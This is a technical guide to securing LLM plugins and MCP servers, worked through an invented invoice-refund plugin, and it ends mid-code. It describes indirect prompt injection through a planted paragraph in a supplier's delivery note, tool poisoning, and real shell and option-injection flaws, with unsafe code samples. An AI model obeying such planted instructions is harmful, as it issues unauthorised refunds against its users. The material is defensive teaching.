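# Secure programming for LLM plugins and the services they call

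## What an LLM plugin is and how a call reaches its code

An LLM plugin is code that a large language model (LLM) can call to read data or take an action. A model on its own only produces text, but plugins let it search for flights, query a company's database, write a file or refund a customer. Here "plugin" covers what vendors variously call tools, extensions, connectors and skills. Most plugins are small programs, and programmers can make the same mistakes in them as in any other software, such as building a database query by joining strings or leaving a password in the source code. Unlike most software, however, a plugin takes input written by a model, which may have just read text from strangers.

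The host application is the program, such as a chat assistant or coding assistant, that runs the model, shows it the available plugins and forwards its calls. A plugin offers one or more tools, each a single operation that the model can call. Each tool has a handler, the function in the plugin's code that runs when the model calls the tool. Arguments are the values that the model supplies to the handler. Most handlers do little themselves and call a downstream service to do the work, such as a database or an API (a programming interface that another system offers).

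### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP servers and skills

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner examined 268 of them that summer in *LLM Platform Security*. A plugin's developer ran its code on their own server and published a manifest and an API specification describing it. The manifest contained a name, authentication details and a short account of the plugin's purpose, in one version for users and another for the model. The API specification listed the addresses ChatGPT could send requests to and the data each one expected. The travel site Kayak's text for the model was a single sentence about searching flights, stays and rental cars. The model used that sentence to decide whether a user's question called for Kayak, and the specification to determine what to send. It could add data the user had never typed, such as their country and state. Users interacted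 with plugins directly only in a few cases, such as logging in.

The format did not last, but the arrangement is still used, most commonly as a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic released in November 2024. A plugin that implements the protocol is an MCP server, whether it runs on the user's laptop or in a data centre. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

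The other current form is the skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) loads when it needs them. The agent may start a skill's script without going through a protocol. The model writes the command that starts the script, and the values in that command come from the same source as the arguments of an MCP tool.

### An invoice plugin

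The examples from here on use one invented plugin. An online shop lets its customers and support staff ask an assistant about invoices, and the assistant accesses the invoices through an MCP server with four tools.

| Tool | What its handler does | Downstream services |
|---|---|---|
| `find_invoice(invoice_id)` | Looks up an invoice and returns its details | Database |
| `export_invoice(invoice_id, filename)` | Writes a copy of the invoice to a file with the given name | Database, file store |
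| `import_attachment(url)` | Downloads a document from a web address, stores it and returns its text | File store |
| `refund_invoice(invoice_id, amount)` | Pays back all or part of an invoice | Database, payment API |

Invoice 1042 belongs to customer 17 and totals €80.

### The path of one call

Suppose that customer 17 asks the assistant to refund invoice 1042. The host application first has to find out what the plugin offers. It sends a request named `tools/list`, and the plugin answers with a definition of each tool. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition includes a name, a description in plain language and an input schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types. A bare definition of the refund tool might look like this:

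```json
{
  "name": "refund_invoice",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an invoice",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Amount in euros" }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The host places the definitions in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. The context also contains the customer's request, the developer's instructions and the results of earlier calls. The model compares the request with the descriptions and picks a tool. Here it would probably call `find_invoice` first, read that the total is €80, and then write a call to `refund_invoice`. The protocol's specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that no person has to choose the tool or fill in the arguments.

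At this point the call is still only text. The host turns it into a `tools/call` request and sends it to the plugin. Without its technical metadata, the request is short:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice_id": "1042", "amount": 80 }
  }
}
```

The host can pause before sending a call and ask the user to confirm it. The protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the host show the arguments first. Host developers don't have to follow either recommendation, so plugin developers cannot count on them.

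When the request arrives, the plugin runs the handler for `refund_invoice` with the two arguments. The handler reads the invoice from the database and calls the payment API to refund €80, using the plugin's credential (a secret such as an API key). The model has caused a program with access to the payment API to run, without ever connecting to the API itself. That program may have much wider rights than the customer.

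The handler returns its result to the host, which adds it to the model's context, where it can affect the next call. Many error messages reach the model the same way, so a model that wrote a date in the wrong format can correct it and try again.

### Where a bad argument comes from

Some harmful arguments come from a hostile user. A customer might type someone else's invoice number into the chat, as attackers have done with web forms for decades, and the model may pass the number to the plugin.

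Others start with hostile text that the model has read on behalf of an honest user. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications* distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants the text in a source that the model will read later. Suppose a support employee asks the assistant to import a delivery note from a supplier's website, and somebody has added a paragraph to the note with instructions for the assistant to refund an unrelated invoice. `import_attachment` returns the note's text, the paragraph enters the context, and the model's next call may issue the refund. The attack works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell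 them apart.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) has ranked prompt injection first in all three editions of its list of risks for LLM applications. It did so again in August 2026 despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The low count should not reassure plugin developers much. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary on the list by the security vendor Invicti, says that each new MCP connection gives the model one more source to read, and that text an attacker plants in a model's long-term memory can affect every later session that draws on it.

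A bad argument can also arise without an attacker. The model may swap two digits in an invoice number and refund the wrong invoice, or write 800 instead of 80. NVIDIA attributes some of these mistakes to randomness in how a model picks its words, and advises developers to design plugins with such mistakes in mind. It adds that errors compound when one plugin's output feeds the next.

The handler receives only a tool name and some values, with no record of whether the figure came from the customer, the database or a paragraph in a delivery note. The plugin must therefore treat every argument as untrusted input, which is a value that an attacker may have influenced and that the code must check before use. This applies even when the user has logged in, because a login shows that customer 17 opened the chat but doesn't show that customer 17 asked for this refund. For the same reason, NVIDIA recommends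 a trust boundary between a model's responses and any code that processes them. Models that resist injection better will make fewer bad calls, but a plugin's author often cannot choose which model or host will call the code.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions, which let a server link one request to the next. A plugin that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished export, can now return an identifier to the model, which passes it back as an ordinary argument. Like every other argument, the identifier has passed through the model's context. The MCP guidance is to check on every call whether the caller has the right to use it.

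### Sources, sinks and sanitisers

Security engineers use three older terms to describe how untrusted input moves through a program. A source is a point where that input enters. A sink is an operation, such as a shell command or a database query, that becomes dangerous when untrusted input reaches it. A sanitiser is code between the two that makes the input safe for that sink by rejecting bad values or converting them into a harmless form. Many vulnerabilities are paths from a source to a sink with no suitable sanitiser. Reviewers can look for these paths by reading the code or using automated tools.

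In the invoice plugin, every argument of every handler is a source. The `filename` flows into a file operation, and without a check the caller decides where on the disk the plugin writes. The `url` flows into a network request, so a caller could make the plugin contact an address inside the shop's own network. The `invoice_id` flows into a database query. Each of these sinks needs its own protection, because making a file name safe to use in a query does not restrict which folder it points to.

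The `amount` is harder to fit into the source-to-sink scheme. A refund of 8,000 satisfies the schema above and contains no suspicious characters, so the handler can detect the error only by comparing the amount with the invoice's total of €80 and any earlier refunds. Even if the amount is correct, the user may not be authorized to request the refund, which only a check of the user's rights can catch. Source-to-sink analysis finds injection flaws well, but it can easily miss a handler that doesn't check whether the refund is allowed.

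Input also reaches the plugin from the services behind it, through sources such as the text of a downloaded document, a database field that a customer filled in or a reply from the payment API. The model's context is a sink for whatever the plugin returns, because hostile text can do its damage there. MCP servers must therefore sanitise their outputs as well as validate their inputs. Sanitising outputs is much less clearly defined than validating inputs. A parameterised query reliably keeps a value from becoming part of a database command, but no known filter removes every instruction that a model might follow.

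### The OWASP lists

In OWASP's first list of LLM risks, from 2023, plugin code had an entry to itself: OWASP's *LLM07*, "Insecure Plugin Design". OWASP gave five common faults:

- The plugin takes all its parameters in a single text field.
- It accepts configuration strings that can override entire settings.
- It accepts raw SQL (the usual language of database queries) or program code in place of parameters.
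- It authenticates the caller without checking authorization for this particular plugin.
- It treats everything from the model as the user's own words and acts on it without further authorization.

The first three faults give the model, and anyone who can influence it, too much freedom in what it sends. OWASP attributed this practice partly to the limited context of models at the time, which encouraged developers to accept free text and skip type checks. A version of `find_invoice` that accepted a fragment of SQL as an "advanced filter" would have the third fault and would be almost identical to one of OWASP's attack scenarios. The last two faults concern authority. In OWASP's scenario for them, injected text causes a code-management plugin to transfer ownership of a user's repositories and lock the user out.

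The remedies in the entry are mostly conventional: typed parameters with range checks, as few rights as the task allows, proper identities for authorization, security testing during development, and manual confirmation of sensitive actions. Where free text is unavoidable, OWASP wanted a second layer of code to parse it into typed calls. It referred developers to two of its general publications for details. The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) is a catalogue of requirements that developers and testers can use to check an application, and the entry relies on it for input validation and access control. The API Security Top 10 covers common flaws in web APIs, and OWASP considered most plugins to be web APIs. Neither publication depends on a particular model or protocol. Both are less dated than the entry's opening claim that the application has no control over a plugin's execution,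 since a host can now hold a call until the user approves it.

The 2025 edition dropped the entry. The Cyber Panel (2025), a security blog, says that OWASP folded it into broader categories. Comparing the entries suggests that the advice on rights and confirmation now fits under *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which covers damaging actions through extensions "sometimes referred to as tools, skills or plugins", regardless of why the model malfunctioned. A plugin's input is the model's output, so the advice on checking arguments is closest to Improper Output Handling, which covers applications that use a model's output without validating it. The supply chain entry had already covered third-party plugins since 2023.

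The 2026 edition kept the same ten categories but changed their order. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, Excessive Agency, which covers a plugin's rights, rose to third place, and Improper Output Handling, which covers checking a plugin's input, fell to tenth. This order is a poor guide to priorities in plugin code because OWASP (2026) based it on expert opinion and thousands of incidents across all kinds of LLM applications. Some of these, such as chatbots with no tools, have little need for argument checks. The discarded 2023 entry is still more directly relevant to someone who writes handlers.

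### Guidance for MCP servers

OWASP returned to the subject in February 2026 with *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development*. The guide treats these servers separately from traditional APIs because they act with permissions delegated by users and one tool call can lead to another, so a single flaw can do more damage. It has eight areas of advice, and the *OWASP MCP Security Guide*, a commentary by the compliance company Bastion, goes through each of them. Much of the advice would suit any web service: schemas for all inputs and outputs, limits on size and request rate, secrets in a vault, containers that run without administrator rights, and error messages that reveal no internal paths.

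Other parts are specific to plugins. A server should never forward a user's access token (a credential that grants specific rights at a specific service) to another service, and the model should have no access to secrets. Reviewers should compare each tool's description with what the code does. The model reads and acts on the description, so a malicious author can hide instructions in it, an attack known as tool poisoning. An author can also alter a tool after a customer has approved it, which OWASP calls a "rug pull". OWASP asks for cryptographic signatures on tool definitions to guard against both attacks, but Bastion points out that MCP has no mechanism for signing them, so a team that wants this protection has to build it. The guide ends with a minimum standard in five groups: identity and policy, isolation between users, controlled tools, schema validation, and hardened deployment with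 monitoring. FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist* lists the items in each group. OWASP's separate list of protocol risks, the *MCP Top 10*, includes missing audit logs and servers that staff have set up without approval.

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published an information sheet, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which argues that MCP has spread faster than its security model has developed. Many implementations omit authentication, a server that a user has approved can often gain new capabilities without further approval, and logging is largely up to the implementer.

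Several of the real cases the NSA cites are coding defects. Open-source agents ran tool parameters without sanitising them, which let attackers execute arbitrary commands. MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, accepted unverified input that led to remote code execution until version 0.14.1 fixed it. The case of GitHub's MCP server involved permissions instead. Users granted it access to all their repositories, and a malicious tool could copy private content into a public one.

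The sheet's advice on parameters is its most useful part for someone writing a handler. The NSA recommends checking each parameter against a schema, an expected range and the context in which the program will use it. In its example, a math plugin's formula and answer both look valid, but a separate "context" parameter makes the program read or write files. The agency also recommends sandboxing each tool, logging every call with its exact parameters, and treating every output as untrusted input to the next step.

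The NSA considers established defences inadequate for agents that call new tools at run time, accept one another's output unchecked and carry context from one task into another. Checks inside a handler will not fix those problems. But the agency also says most of its recommendations fit into standard software practice, and ordinary input checks could have prevented the command execution it describes.

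The OWASP guide and the NSA sheet both predate the July 2026 revision of MCP; the sheet cites the November 2025 revision. Their passages on session hijacking therefore concern protocol sessions, which current servers no longer need. Their advice on tokens, validation and separation between users still applies.

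## Checking arguments from the model and responses from the service

If `refund_invoice` takes separate parameters, each with its own name and type, the plugin can check every value before accessing the database. With a single text argument, the model could pass a phrase such as "80 euros back on invoice 1042". The handler would then have to work out which number is the invoice and which is the amount, and handle phrases that contain three numbers or none.

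The bare definition of `refund_invoice` shown earlier has separate parameters, but its types are loose: any string can be the invoice number and any number can be the amount. A tighter input schema looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice_id": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
    "amount_cents": {
      "type": "integer",
      "minimum": 1,
      "description": "Refund in euro cents: 8000 means 80 euros"
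    }
  },
  "required": ["invoice_id", "amount_cents"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Using whole cents avoids floating-point rounding errors. The last line is easy to forget, but without it JSON Schema permits unlisted fields. A call could then include an extra `currency` or `account` field, and a handler that forwards all its arguments to the payment API would send it too.

Here is what happens to four calls for invoice 1042, which totals €80:

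| Arguments | Schema check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice_id: 1042, amount_cents: 8000` | Passes | The handler refunds €80 |
| `invoice_id: "1042", amount_cents: 8000` | Fails: text instead of an integer | The handler never runs |
| `invoice_id: 1042, amount_cents: -8000` | Fails: below the minimum of 1 | The handler never runs |
| `invoice_id: 1042, amount_cents: 9000` | Passes | The handler has to catch the error itself |

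According to the Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors* and *Schema libraries*, the official Python and TypeScript development kits check arguments against the schema before calling the handler, so developers don't need to repeat the check. They should still test how strict it is, because Pydantic, a validation library common in Python plugins, by default converts the text "1042" to the integer 1042 instead of rejecting it.

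### Form and meaning

The €90 refund passes because a schema checks only the form of a call. Checks of meaning need the invoice, the date or the user's rights, so they belong in the handler:

```python
invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id, owner=user)
if invoice is None:
    raise ToolError("No such invoice is available to this user.")

remaining = invoice.total_cents - invoice.refunded_cents
if amount_cents > remaining:
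    raise ToolError("Amount exceeds the refundable balance. "
                    "Ask the user how much to refund.")
```

This version is for customers; support staff would need a different access rule. The `user` value comes from the authenticated request, never from the model's arguments. The code subtracts earlier refunds because otherwise two €50 refunds would each pass a check against the €80 total. Two simultaneous calls could still both pass, so the payment service has to enforce the limit as well.

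*Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (Barthelet, 2025) gives a similar case from a flight-booking tool. A schema can require the departure date to be in the form dd/mm/yyyy, but it cannot require the date to be in the future, because that depends on the day of the call.

### Full JSON Schema since July 2026

An MCP input schema can now express some rules that used to need code. Before the revision of 28 July 2026, it could contain little more than a list of properties, their types and which ones the tool required. Since then, it can use all of JSON Schema 2020-12, including alternatives (`oneOf`), conditions (`if` and `then`) and references to other definitions (`$ref`).

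*Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates two versions of a transfer tool for a fictitious bank that requires an approval code for transfers above $10,000. One version mentions the rule only in the tool's description. The other uses `if` and `then` to make the code a required field above that amount. The stricter schema still cannot establish that somebody approved the transfer. The demonstration's schema contains the code itself, where any client can read it. Caldeira calls the code a placeholder and says that a production system should verify the approval on the server.

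A richer schema language also lets a malicious plugin author attack the software that processes the schema. A `$ref` can point to a web address, and a host that fetched it automatically would send requests wherever the author chose, including inside the host's own network. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) therefore forbids automatic fetching, except as an option that is off by default. If an external reference stays unresolved, the software should reject the schema, because treating the missing part as permissive would let any value through.

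Nested alternatives in a schema can make validation take a very long time. The protocol recommends limiting the schema's depth, its number of subschemas or the time allowed for each validation.

Plugin authors can avoid both problems by keeping schemas flat and self-contained. Models may also handle such schemas better. Fox (2026) reports in *Do stricter MCP tool schemas increase agent reliability?* that the Python framework FastMCP stopped using references for lists of permitted values after several models failed to handle the references.

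### Allowlists, standard forms and length limits

The `filename` argument of `export_invoice` is harder to restrict than an amount because it is text. An allowlist states which values the plugin accepts and rejects everything else. A blocklist works the other way round, and it fails on the first bad value its author didn't think of. MCP's own rule for tool names is an allowlist: under the Model Context Protocol, a name should have between 1 and 128 characters, all of them unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores, hyphens or dots. The file name can have a similar rule:

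```json
"filename": {
  "type": "string",
  "maxLength": 64,
  "pattern": "^[A-Za-z0-9_-]{1,60}\\.pdf$"
}
```

The `^` and `$` make the pattern cover the whole value. Without them, JSON Schema accepts any text that contains a matching piece. In Python's standard regular expressions, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so code that does its own check of the name should use `fullmatch`. The file operation, not the pattern, determines which folder the file ends up in.

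When there are only a few valid values, an `enum` can list them all. This stops the model from inventing a value but not from choosing the wrong one. Fox gave GPT-4.1 mini 17 expenses to record, each under one of a fixed set of categories. With the list alone, the model chose the expected category in 13 of the 16 calls it made. With a description of each category as well, it made all 17 calls and got 15 right. At least one miss was debatable, since a spa treatment could count as health or beauty.

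Many values can be written in several equivalent ways, such as with capital letters, a different Unicode encoding or escaped characters. If a handler checks one form and a later component converts it to another, the program uses an unchecked value. The safe order is to convert the value to a standard form once, check the result, and use only that result.

Even well-behaved models can return arguments that don't exactly match the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns that Claude may return an `enum` value with different capitalization from the schema, and advises developers to ignore case when comparing. The handler should then use its own spelling of the matching value.

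Conversion can also go too far. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) stripped case, spaces and punctuation from models' answers before scoring them, which removed 10 false errors, such as a missing full stop after "Inc". That is reasonable for scoring, but stripping hyphens in a handler could make two customers' invoice numbers identical.

Length limits protect memory and downstream services from oversized input, and they leave less room for anything hidden in a text field. Arrays need a maximum number of items, and numbers need an upper bound. For example, if the shop never refunds more than €2,000 through the assistant, `amount_cents` should have a `maximum` of 200000.

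### Where free text is unavoidable

Suppose support staff want to search for "unpaid invoices over 50 euros since March". For cases like this, OWASP advises the second layer of typed calls mentioned earlier. A parser turns the sentence into a structure with a status of `unpaid`, a lower limit of 5,000 cents and a start date of 1 March. The plugin checks that structure against a schema, as it does for any other call, and passes only the structure to the database code. The parser should reject a phrase it can't interpret and never pass the leftover words along. If the parser is itself a language model, its output is as untrusted as the original sentence.

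Often the plugin doesn't need a parser. If the search tool has fields for status, amount and date, the host's model will convert the user's request into those fields when it writes the call. The plugin then needs free text only for things people will read, such as a note explaining a refund. It can limit the note's length and store it without ever interpreting it.

### What schema-constrained output guarantees

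Model providers can now enforce a tool's schema while the model writes its output, which it does in small pieces called tokens. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes how the provider turns the schema into a grammar and, at each step, lets the model choose only tokens that keep the output valid. The model therefore cannot put the string "1042" where the schema requires an integer.

The guarantee doesn't cover the full schema, because Anthropic's strict mode doesn't support minimum and maximum values, string lengths or `oneOf`. Of the three faulty calls in the table, strict mode would prevent only the one with the wrong type, and a refund of −8,000 cents could still get through. The output may also break the schema when the model refuses a request or reaches its token limit. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists the same two exceptions.

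Making calls follow the schema perfectly does little to make their values correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models' calls with the expected function and arguments on a public benchmark. The Llama and Mistral models' calls were already well formed, and constraining them to the schema changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested four open models on 300 restaurant orders, with and without an enforced schema. With enforcement, every order from every model was valid in form. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81.3% of the orders exactly right, compared with 83.0% without enforcement, a difference that could be chance. The smallest, Gemma 2 2B, got 2.0% right and accepted an order it should have stopped in 41.7% of cases. Qwen3 was asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and ordered two with avocado. Enforcing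 the schema did cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%. Li's menu was small and artificial, and the scoring counted even a missing default size as an error, so the percentages are a poor guide to performance in a real restaurant.

Stronger models make fewer such mistakes, but stricter schemas did not reduce them in Fox's tests. GPT-4.1 mini always wrote dates in the right format, but it got 5 of 17 wrong under each of four schemas of varying strictness, mostly through errors like counting back one Monday instead of two. GPT-5.3 Codex got all 17 right under all four.

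Anthropic advertises strict mode as removing the need "to validate and retry tool calls", while the MCP specification requires servers to validate all inputs. A developer who controls both the request to the model and the function it calls can rely on strict mode for the argument types, but an MCP server may get calls from hosts that don't use strict mode, or from a script instead of a model. Strict mode also doesn't stop a prompt injection from making the model refund an unrelated invoice, because that call still matches the schema.

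In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) steered the model instead of fixing the code. They added security guidance to tool descriptions and had the model review its own calls. Only 0.13% of 792 malicious prompts then succeeded. That is a strong result for little effort, and the method is a useful stopgap for an operator who can't change a plugin's code. But it protects only calls from a model that reads the guidance, so an attacker can still exploit a flawed handler by sending it a request directly.

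### Errors that help the model and errors that help an attacker

When a check fails, the developer has to decide how much the plugin should reveal. A model can correct its call only if it receives the error, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) used to be ambiguous about whether invalid arguments should produce a protocol error, which the host may not pass to the model. Barthelet describes the coding assistant Cursor sending a flight tool the same past date three times because the explanation never reached the model. Under the MCP revision of 25 November 2025, servers should return validation failures as tool execution errors. These are ordinary results with an error flag, and hosts should pass them to the model.

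In Caldeira's bank example, both versions of the tool received a $12,500 transfer without the approval code, and neither recorded it. The version with the rule in its description replied only "transfer rejected", so the agent couldn't tell what to fix. The stricter version named the missing field, so the agent copied the code from the user's prompt, and the second attempt succeeded. Caldeira recommends limiting retries and blocking identical ones.

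The same detail can help an attacker. In one of OWASP's scenarios for insecure plugins, the attacker sends crafted text to an unchecked field and learns from the error messages which known flaws to try. By default, the Python kit for MCP limits what error messages reveal. If the code raises a `ToolError`, the model receives the developer's message. If it raises an `MCPError`, the kit forwards the text to the host unchanged, so developers shouldn't copy a database driver's message into it. If the code crashes in any other way, the model receives only a notice that the call failed, and the details go to the server's log.

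The order of the checks can leak information even when the messages are carefully worded. If the handler compared the amount with the balance before checking who owns the invoice, a customer could try amounts on somebody else's invoice and see whether the reply was "too high" or "not permitted". Each reply would halve the range, so 20 calls would reveal any balance up to €10,000 to the cent. The code above therefore checks ownership first. It also gives the same reply for a missing invoice and for another customer's, so callers can't find out which invoice numbers exist.

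Caldeira would have error messages identify schema violations but not explain business rejections, such as insufficient funds. The MCP specification, however, counts business errors among those a model can use to correct itself. For the invoice plugin, it is better to base the detail in an error message on the caller's rights than on the type of error. A customer who may read invoice 1042 can already see its total, so a message about the refundable balance reveals nothing new. A caller without that right should learn nothing about the invoice.

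Helpful error messages carry a risk even without an attacker. If an error message shows that €80 is left, the model may change the amount from 9000 to 8000 cents and call again, although the user never agreed to the lower sum. Li advises asking for clarification instead of repairing safety-critical fields automatically. Since the July 2026 revision, a server can ask for clarification by returning a request for more input, which the host answers before it repeats the call. The repeated call may include state that the server issued earlier, which the handler also has to check because the client could have altered it.

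### Responses from the service

The handler should also validate the payment API's reply. After requesting a refund, it should check that the reply has the expected fields, that the status is one the plugin knows, and that the amount equals the 8,000 cents requested. If the handler can't interpret the reply, it should report the outcome as unknown rather than failed. The refund may have gone through, and a model that receives "failed" may try again and pay the customer twice.

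An output schema does for results what the input schema does for arguments. In MCP it is optional. If a tool has one, the server must return structured results that match it, and the host should check them. Few developers bother: Shi and colleagues collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers, and only 234 had an output schema. One for `find_invoice` could be this short:

```json
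{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice_id": { "type": "integer" },
    "status": { "enum": ["open", "paid", "refunded"] },
    "total_cents": { "type": "integer" },
    "refunded_cents": { "type": "integer" }
  },
  "required": ["invoice_id", "status", "total_cents", "refunded_cents"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The database row behind it probably also has the customer's address, internal remarks and perhaps a payment reference, none of which the model needs to answer a question about an invoice. The handler should copy only the four named fields into its result. If it copied the whole row and deleted the sensitive parts, any column somebody added later would go to the model. Copying named fields also keeps out most secrets.

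These four fields also leave no room for an instruction, because each holds only a number, a true-or-false value or a choice from a fixed list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) bases a defence on this restriction. One model reads the untrusted text but can't act, and it may pass only values of these types to a second model that can. For a shopping agent, the reading model reduced each product review to two numbers, which scored how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The design stopped all injection attacks in the paper's case studies. It doesn't check whether the text is true, so a dishonest review can still earn a high score.

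*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) applies a looser version of the idea to existing tools. Before the call, the model states what data it expects and in what format. A model then extracts only that data from the result. This works with more kinds of data, including text, but the protection is weaker because the extracting model reads the hostile text and could follow it.

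### Text that the model has to read

`import_attachment` can't use either approach fully, because its purpose is to return a document's text. The plugin can at least keep that text apart from its own messages and label where it came from:

```json
{
  "source": "supplier website, unverified",
  "untrusted_text": "Delivery note 318: four boxes, received 2 June ..."
}
```

Labels like these make a model more likely to treat the text as data, but they cannot guarantee this, because the label is just more text in the same stream. An attacker can imitate the mark that ends the untrusted part. Using a random mark for each call prevents this, but the model may still follow an instruction inside the marks. Jacob and colleagues see a similar weakness in training models to resist injection and in filtering suspicious text, since attackers can adapt to either defence.

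A label that marks text as untrusted is more dependable when ordinary code acts on it. Once labeled text enters the conversation, the host can require the user to confirm any later refund, however the model interprets the text.

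## Passing arguments safely to shells, databases and file systems

After an argument passes its checks, the handler still has to send it to the software that does the work. `export_invoice` may start a program that makes a PDF, and `find_invoice` sends a query to a database. Shells, databases and code interpreters all parse text as a language, so if a handler builds that text by joining strings, part of an argument can become a command. File paths have a much simpler syntax, but two dots in a path still mean "go up one folder".

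### Shell commands

A shell reads a line of text and starts other programs. Spaces separate the arguments, and characters such as semicolons and quotes have special meanings. Suppose `export_invoice` uses a command-line program called `make-pdf`, which takes a source file and a target file:

```python
# Unsafe: a shell interprets the whole line
subprocess.run(f"make-pdf {source} {target}", shell=True)

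# Safe: no shell, a fixed program and one list item per argument
subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/make-pdf", "--", source, target],
               check=True, timeout=30)
```

In the unsafe version, a space in the target's name splits it into two arguments, and a semicolon ends the command and starts another. In the safe version, the operating system starts `make-pdf` and passes it each list item as a single argument, whatever characters the item contains. The program's name must stay fixed in the code, because an argument list gives no protection if the model can choose what to run.

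Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, used an automated scanner to find a serious flaw in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop inside a container. One of bytebot's 16 MCP tools, `computer_write_file`, takes a path and the contents to write there. Its handler inserted the path, without checking or escaping it, into shell commands that began with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. Anyone who could influence the path could therefore run any command as administrator inside the container.

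The US National Vulnerability Database published its entry on the flaw in July 2026. Its *CVE-2026-30631 Detail* (2026) lists a September 2025 version of the code as affected but no corrected version. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 9.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-30631* (2026).

The handler did not need a shell, because every common programming language has a function that writes bytes to a path and treats a semicolon as an ordinary character in the file name. The administrator rights were a second defect, since they let anyone who exploited a mistake in one tool control the whole container. If some files must belong to an administrator, a small helper with a fixed command can be used only to set their ownership.

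Quotation marks around the value don't fix the problem. Context-sync, another server that Sun and colleagues examined, put a path between double quotes in a shell command, so a path containing a double quote could close the quoted string early. In their tests, the model often escaped or removed the suspicious characters before calling the tool, and it passed them on intact only after several rewordings of the request. A developer who tried a few hostile prompts by hand could easily have concluded that the handler was safe.

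If a plugin must use a shell, Python's `shlex.quote` escapes a value correctly for Unix shells, but not for Windows. Windows also runs batch files through its command interpreter, even when the code doesn't request a shell, so a plugin should not pass untrusted arguments to batch files.

### When an argument becomes an option

Removing the shell leaves a smaller problem, because the program that receives the arguments also interprets them. Most command-line programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option. Anthropic's own Git server, mcp-server-git, had this flaw until version 2025.12.17. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) reports that the tools `git_diff` and `git_checkout` passed their arguments to Git without checking them. A value that should have named a branch could instead be an option, such as the one that makes Git write its output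 to a file the caller chooses. He and colleagues recommend library functions or calls that avoid the shell, but that would not have been enough here, because Git itself interprets the hyphen.

Many programs treat `--` as the end of the options, which is why the safe call to `make-pdf` includes it. Git, however, uses `--` to separate versions from file paths, so a branch name comes before the marker and gets no protection. Branch names cannot begin with a hyphen, so a handler can reject any value that does and then check that the branch exists.

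The file name pattern suggested earlier for `export_invoice` has a gap of this kind, because it allows a hyphen as the first character. A better pattern starts with a letter or digit:

```json
"pattern": "^[A-Za-z0-9][A-Za-z0-9_-]{0,59}\\.pdf$"
```

Passing the full path also helps, since `/data/invoices/...` begins with a slash.

Developers can't remove the shell from a tool whose purpose is to run shell commands. They have to examine the text of each command to decide whether to allow it, which is much harder. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for example, restricts where commands may write files. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026), versions before 2.0.55 failed to validate one combination of two ordinary text commands, `echo` and `sed`, which an attacker could use to write outside the project. The attack worked only if the user had told Claude Code to accept edits automatically.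 A shell has so many ways to express the same action that a text filter is likely to miss some, so such tools need limits on what the process itself can do. An ordinary plugin with one fixed job has no reason to use a shell.

Even a call that passes its arguments safely can start a vulnerable program. For example, `make-pdf` may have its own bugs, or may fetch images from any web address in the source file.

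### Database queries

SQL injection has the same cause as shell injection. The handler joins an argument to a query, and the database parses the result as one statement:

```python
# Unsafe: the argument becomes part of the statement
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE invoice_id = '{invoice_id}'")

# Safe: the statement is fixed and the values are separate
db.execute(
    "SELECT invoice_id, status, total_cents, refunded_cents "
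    "FROM invoices WHERE invoice_id = %s AND customer_id = %s",
    (invoice_id, user.customer_id),
)
```

The second version uses bound parameters. The `%s` marks show where values belong, and the database driver either sends the values separately or quotes them correctly itself, so a value cannot change the structure of the statement. Because the marks look like Python's string formatting, it is easy to write a percent sign instead of the comma that should separate the statement from the values. The percent sign inserts the values into the statement before it reaches the driver, which brings the flaw back.

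The schema shown earlier accepts only whole numbers as invoice numbers, so the unsafe query would be hard to exploit today. But its safety would depend on a line in a different part of the program. If the shop later changed to invoice numbers such as "2026-1042", a developer would loosen the schema to accept text and might never look at the query. Binding takes no extra work, and its safety doesn't depend on the schema.

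A parameter can stand only for a value, not for the name of a table or column. If users can sort invoices by date or amount, the handler should look up the column in a fixed list:

```python
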